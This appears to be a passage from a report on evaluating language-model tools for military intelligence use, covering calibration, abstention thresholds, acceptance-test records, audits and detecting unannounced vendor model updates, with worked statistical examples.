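DARPA's main criticism of current evaluations is that they resemble quizzes for people. There is no reason to assume that a model will give the same answer to a simple rewording of a question, let alone perform equally well in a real application. Kim and Kang found that confidence scores changed with the prompt even when the answer stayed the same.

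A team can already reword queries to test how stable a tool's answers are, but rewordings can't replace new queries and shouldn't be counted as new ones. Suppose the team writes five versions of each of 200 queries, and the tool answers the same 10 queries wrongly in every version. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the 50 errors would give a 95% upper bound of 6.3% on the error rate. But the team has tested only 200 situations and found 10 failures, for which the bound is 8.3%.

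It isn't clear how far any mathematical guarantee could extend to real operations. A guarantee that covers changes in what reports mean, as in the login-failure example, would need either an assumption about the world or new labels, however good the theory of the model is.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has also worked on reject options, another name for abstention. This work is relevant to deferral, but a method that works on a research dataset still needs to be tested with the queries and analysts of the unit that will use it.

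### Published test results

Most of the public evidence from people in or near the military concerns how they respond to AI. Neither the West Point experiment nor the project with language analysts measured a language model's calibration, the coverage of its prediction sets or the error rate after deferral. The public figures for GenAI.mil are mainly user counts.

Researchers who tested offline models for air operations in 2026 scored how the models communicated uncertainty. This comes closer to testing calibration, but a model can communicate uncertainty well without being calibrated. For example, experts may approve of the answer "probably a fire, but check the generator" even if the model is wrong half the time when it says "probably."

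Testers can check the calibration of such wording more easily when the words have fixed meanings. US intelligence standards define "likely" as a chance of 55% to 80%. If a tool calls 100 assessments "likely" and 45 prove correct, it is overconfident by that standard. A team could then change the tool's wording for such cases to "roughly even chance", which is post-hoc recalibration with words instead of numbers.

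Defense benchmarks such as SALUTE can help a team choose which models to try. But the team can't set the headquarters tool's abstention threshold from a benchmark score alone, because the threshold depends on the tool's own prompt, settings and mix of reports.

Defense organizations may have run such tests and classified the results. Some secrecy is justified, because a table of error rates by mission type would show an adversary where a tool is easiest to fool. Overall figures reveal much less. A program could publish its answer rate, its selective risk and the number of labeled queries behind them without describing any report. Until more programs do so, outsiders have to rely on exam questions and civilian tasks, and they can't tell whether a tool has been tested well or not at all.

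### What an acceptance test should record

The list below is an inference from the guidance and from the ways the guarantees fail, not an official form. *JSP 936 Part 1* directly supports recording data provenance, performance targets and retests after changes. The details about prompts, model settings and thresholds come mainly from the experiments on language models.

| Entry | Example for the headquarters tool | Problem it helps to catch |
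|---|---|---|
| Source and date of the calibration data | 499 reports from land exercises, March to June, with labels from two analysts | The threshold is out of date after a move to a port |
| Exact model and serving setup | Model version, prompt, numerical precision, temperature and method of scoring confidence | A compressed copy uses the old threshold |
| Target error rate | At most 7% of answered queries, with 95% confidence, at an answer rate of about 70% | A contractor promises "95% coverage" without specifying which kind |
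| Results by mission type | Answers, errors and deferrals for each event type and reporting unit | A good average hides a dangerous group |
| Events that void the approval | New model version, changed settings, new type of mission or failed audit | Nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |

Suppose an independent team tests the tool on 1,000 new reports. The tool answers 700 and gets 35 wrong, so the upper bound on its error rate is 6.6%, which is within the 7% target. But 8 of the errors are among the 40 answers labeled "cyber intrusion", an error rate of 20%. With so few answers, the true rate could be as high as 33%. The commander might reasonably approve the tool for everything else and send all suspected intrusions to analysts.

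Without those answers, the tool has 27 errors in 660, or 4.1%, with an upper bound of about 5.6%. The team can't properly claim that bound until it confirms it on new reports, because it dropped the worst group after seeing the results. The change also raises deferred queries from 300 to 340 a day, and the five analysts can review only 325. The record should therefore include the expected number of deferrals, the staff available to handle them, and the analysts' own error rate on deferred queries.

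Events such as a new model version or a different prompt should void the approval at once. Changes such as a sudden shift in how often the tool uses each label should trigger a review. For the headquarters tool, 17 errors in an audit of 200 answers could be the limit for suspending automatic answers. An expiry date is also useful, because a change in what reports mean may not set off any alarm.

The team can look for unannounced changes to a vendor's model by running the same 50 test queries every morning and comparing the confidence scores with the recorded ones. Small differences can be random, so the team should first measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. A contract that requires advance notice of updates would be better.

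At six minutes per report, analysts need 100 hours to label 1,000 test reports and about 50 more to label the 499 calibration reports. The team can reuse the event-type labels when the vendor updates the model, as long as the labeled reports still resemble current ones. But the independent team should hold back some labeled reports for testing the final version, because repeated tests on the same reports can inflate the results.
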